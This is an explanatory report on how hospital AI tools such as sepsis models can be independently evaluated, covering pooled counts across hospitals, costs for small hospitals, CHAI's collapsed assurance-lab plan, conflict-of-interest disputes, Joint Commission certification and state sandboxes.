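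Hospitals can evaluate a model together without sharing patient records. Each hospital runs the same code on its own data and sends back only counts. If the model gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, each hospital sends 101 rows, one for each score. Each row gives how many encounters with sepsis, and how many without, had that score as their highest counted score. Anyone can use these rows to calculate the AUROC and the sensitivity and PPV at every threshold. Hospitals may have to merge rows with very few patients so that nobody can identify them.

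The four health systems that tested version 2 pooled results in a similar way. The method also shows how much performance varies between hospitals, which an average would hide. Its weakness is that members cannot see mistakes in each other's data.

### Small hospitals

The cost of testing is a serious objection to these arrangements. Brian Anderson leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit group of health systems and technology companies. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, he described one of the country's best-resourced hospitals as spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. A rural hospital cannot afford to spend that much on oversight.

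Sharing one team would help hospitals because most of the work needs doing only once. The team could write the protocol, label definition and analysis code for all of them, and each hospital would then match the code to its own records. Pooling their data would also solve the shortage of patients. Ten hospitals with 40 sepsis cases a year each would have enough cases in under three months for a rough estimate of sensitivity.

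The pooled figure might still be wrong for one of the ten hospitals, so each should do a small check. PPV is the easiest measure to start with because alerts are much more common than sepsis. If about 15% of alerts are correct, reviewing the charts behind 100 of them gives the PPV to within about seven percentage points. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year that flags one in ten would have 100 alerts in about ten weeks. The review would take 25 hours at 15 minutes a chart, but it would not find the sepsis cases the model had missed.

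The Health AI Partnership already provides some of this help through a network that gives technical assistance to community and rural sites, Fierce Healthcare reports. Epic's testing software could also help these sites, as long as they or the partnership choose the label and keep the raw scores. Jain and colleagues expect evaluation to begin in specialised laboratories and move gradually to shared software that hospitals run themselves. They also say that only a local test can show how a tool works within a hospital's own routines. One of the two lead authors works for a venture capital firm, but this part of their argument has no obvious benefit for investors.

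### Academic centres and rival models

University hospitals have published most of the critical tests of Epic's models, and they have the statisticians to do more. They also build their own models, including the Johns Hopkins sepsis system that a company now sells and the Stanford model that its developers compared with Epic's end-of-life index. So a vendor may reasonably worry that such an evaluator wants its product to fail or to learn how the product works.

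Fierce Healthcare reports that intellectual property was among the main worries about putting testing laboratories in academic centres. Measuring accuracy doesn't have to expose trade secrets, because an evaluator needs the scores, the times and the outcomes, but not the model's code or weights.

Bias against a competitor is harder to prevent. An evaluator should declare any competing model, including one it has not yet sold, and a team with such a model should not write the protocol alone. The vendor could also be allowed to reject one proposed evaluator without giving a reason, but a right to reject several would let it look for a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did. Publishing the counts also helps, because readers can then find errors like the one that favoured Stanford's model.

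### The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories

The most ambitious plan for outside testing came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" in late 2023 to check whether AI tools were safe, fair and effective. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* says that member institutions such as Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford would host the labs. CHAI (2024) published draft rules for certifying them, and Anderson told Axios that the labs would have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose models they tested.

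The plan did not settle who would pay the labs. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that at a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the labs' main customers would be and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson promised two working labs by the end of the year and spoke of about 30 in all.

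The first test service opened in 2025. The company BeeKeeperAI would run vendors' heart failure models on patient data from the medical schools at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, the service could not offer hospitals local validation, so a hospital would learn how a model performed on a broad set of patients but would still have to test it on its own patients.

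By then CHAI had largely given up on the network. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the idea had collapsed near the start of 2025, although in June 2025 he had told members that the labs were "not dead". He called the plan a misstep and said hospitals had turned out to want help monitoring the tools they had already bought. CHAI turned to promoting companies that sell monitoring software. In February 2026 one of these companies said CHAI had asked them to stop describing themselves as CHAI-certified.

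A laboratory with a fixed set of test patients also has to prevent vendors from gaming the test. If the data are public, a vendor can train its model on them. BeeKeeperAI's platform guards against this by running the model in a closed environment. But a vendor that may submit many versions can still keep the one that scored best by chance. If chance typically moved each version's AUROC by 0.01, the best of 20 equally good versions would score up to about 0.02 too high. The laboratory can limit the number of attempts, report all of them and replace the test patients regularly. A silent run at a hospital has less of this problem because the vendor finishes the model before the patients arrive.

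### The dispute over large technology companies

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your Algorithm Ready for Prime Time* (2024) named Google and Microsoft among those behind the plan for the labs, alongside the FDA and ONC. Critics thought this gave companies that sell AI a role in evaluating it. Fierce Healthcare reports that Republican members of Congress complained to the FDA in June 2024 and warned that small businesses were not guaranteed a place in CHAI's governance. The investment firm a16z was among those who argued that large companies could use the group to keep startups out of the market. Two federal health officials left CHAI's board in July.

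The Trump administration went further in October 2025, when Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused CHAI of trying to act as a regulator and said taxpayers would not fund assurance labs. O'Neill also called the group a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon then left the group. Anderson replied that CHAI was neither a gatekeeper nor a quasi-regulator and that it wanted to build trust through transparency.

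The critics had interests too. a16z invests in startups that compete with large companies, and O'Neill and Makary objected partly to CHAI's ties with the Biden administration. But their objection to CHAI's structure is sound. A group whose members sell AI has a conflict of interest if it also certifies the testers, even if no member ever interferes.

Removing the largest companies would not have ended that conflict. Fierce Healthcare reports that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, so CHAI may gain when their products sell. Large AI companies also still support some of its work. CHAI (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had donated licences for up to 2,000 public health workers to try generative AI. The donation is unrelated to testing hospital tools, but CHAI would need to disclose it if it evaluated either company's products.

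Smaller projects have taken up parts of the original idea. The American Heart Association is developing a laboratory with a company called Dandelion Health to test predictive models for heart disease and related conditions.

### Accreditors

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American health systems, has more influence over hospitals than any laboratory. Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with CHAI to write guidance and develop a certification programme. The voluntary certification opened in June 2026 and covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training. Joint Commission (2026) states that the programme does not validate or certify individual AI products.

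Hackensack Meridian Health, an 18-hospital system in New Jersey, received the first certificate in late July. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* reports that applicants must already have processes for responsible AI use, monitor quality, and take part in voluntary reporting of safety events. A hospital could meet these conditions and still use a sepsis model that nobody outside the vendor had tested. CHAI's matching guidance does cover vendor oversight, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman.

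Without calculating an AUROC itself, an accreditor could ask a hospital to produce a dated protocol, a score log and a local result for each high-risk model, and to say who paid for the test. This would require little of the accreditor and would reveal which hospitals had relied on the vendor's report. Small hospitals would need a shared service first, or the requirement would exclude them.

### Government

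The federal government has mostly stepped back from testing clinical AI, although NIH, its medical research agency, ran a pilot assurance laboratory for research with the nonprofit MITRE. States have become more active. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports that several are testing healthcare AI in "sandboxes", where companies can try products under agreed conditions. Anderson told her that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that the tools worked.

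In October 2026, Utah announced a network of outside evaluators that includes CHAI, a Stanford research centre and several companies. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the evaluators will assess a product's expected benefit, how it could fail and what evidence could change the decision, while the state decides whether to admit it. Separating the assessment from the decision is a good start, but the evaluators' independence will also depend on who chooses and pays them. The three pilots announced so far cover acne care, pelvic physical therapy and prescription renewals, so they will not show how well this arrangement would work for a hospital sepsis alert.

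The Bandwidth's *Decoding Health AI* describes another proposal, in which states would license private organisations to certify AI companies that volunteer. An organisation that lost its independence from industry would lose its licence, and certified companies might face less legal liability. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors before the trial, yet 29% of audits were still false. The threat of losing a licence would probably not be enough without random assignment and repeat checks, especially if certification protected companies from lawsuits.

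Public officials may not be neutral either. KFF Health News' *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* found that federal officials used a private chat room to invite companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to a February 2026 FDA meeting that was not on the agency's public calendar. Regulators need to hear from the companies they oversee, but an agency that tested those companies' products would need the same public protocol and limits on write access as any other tester.
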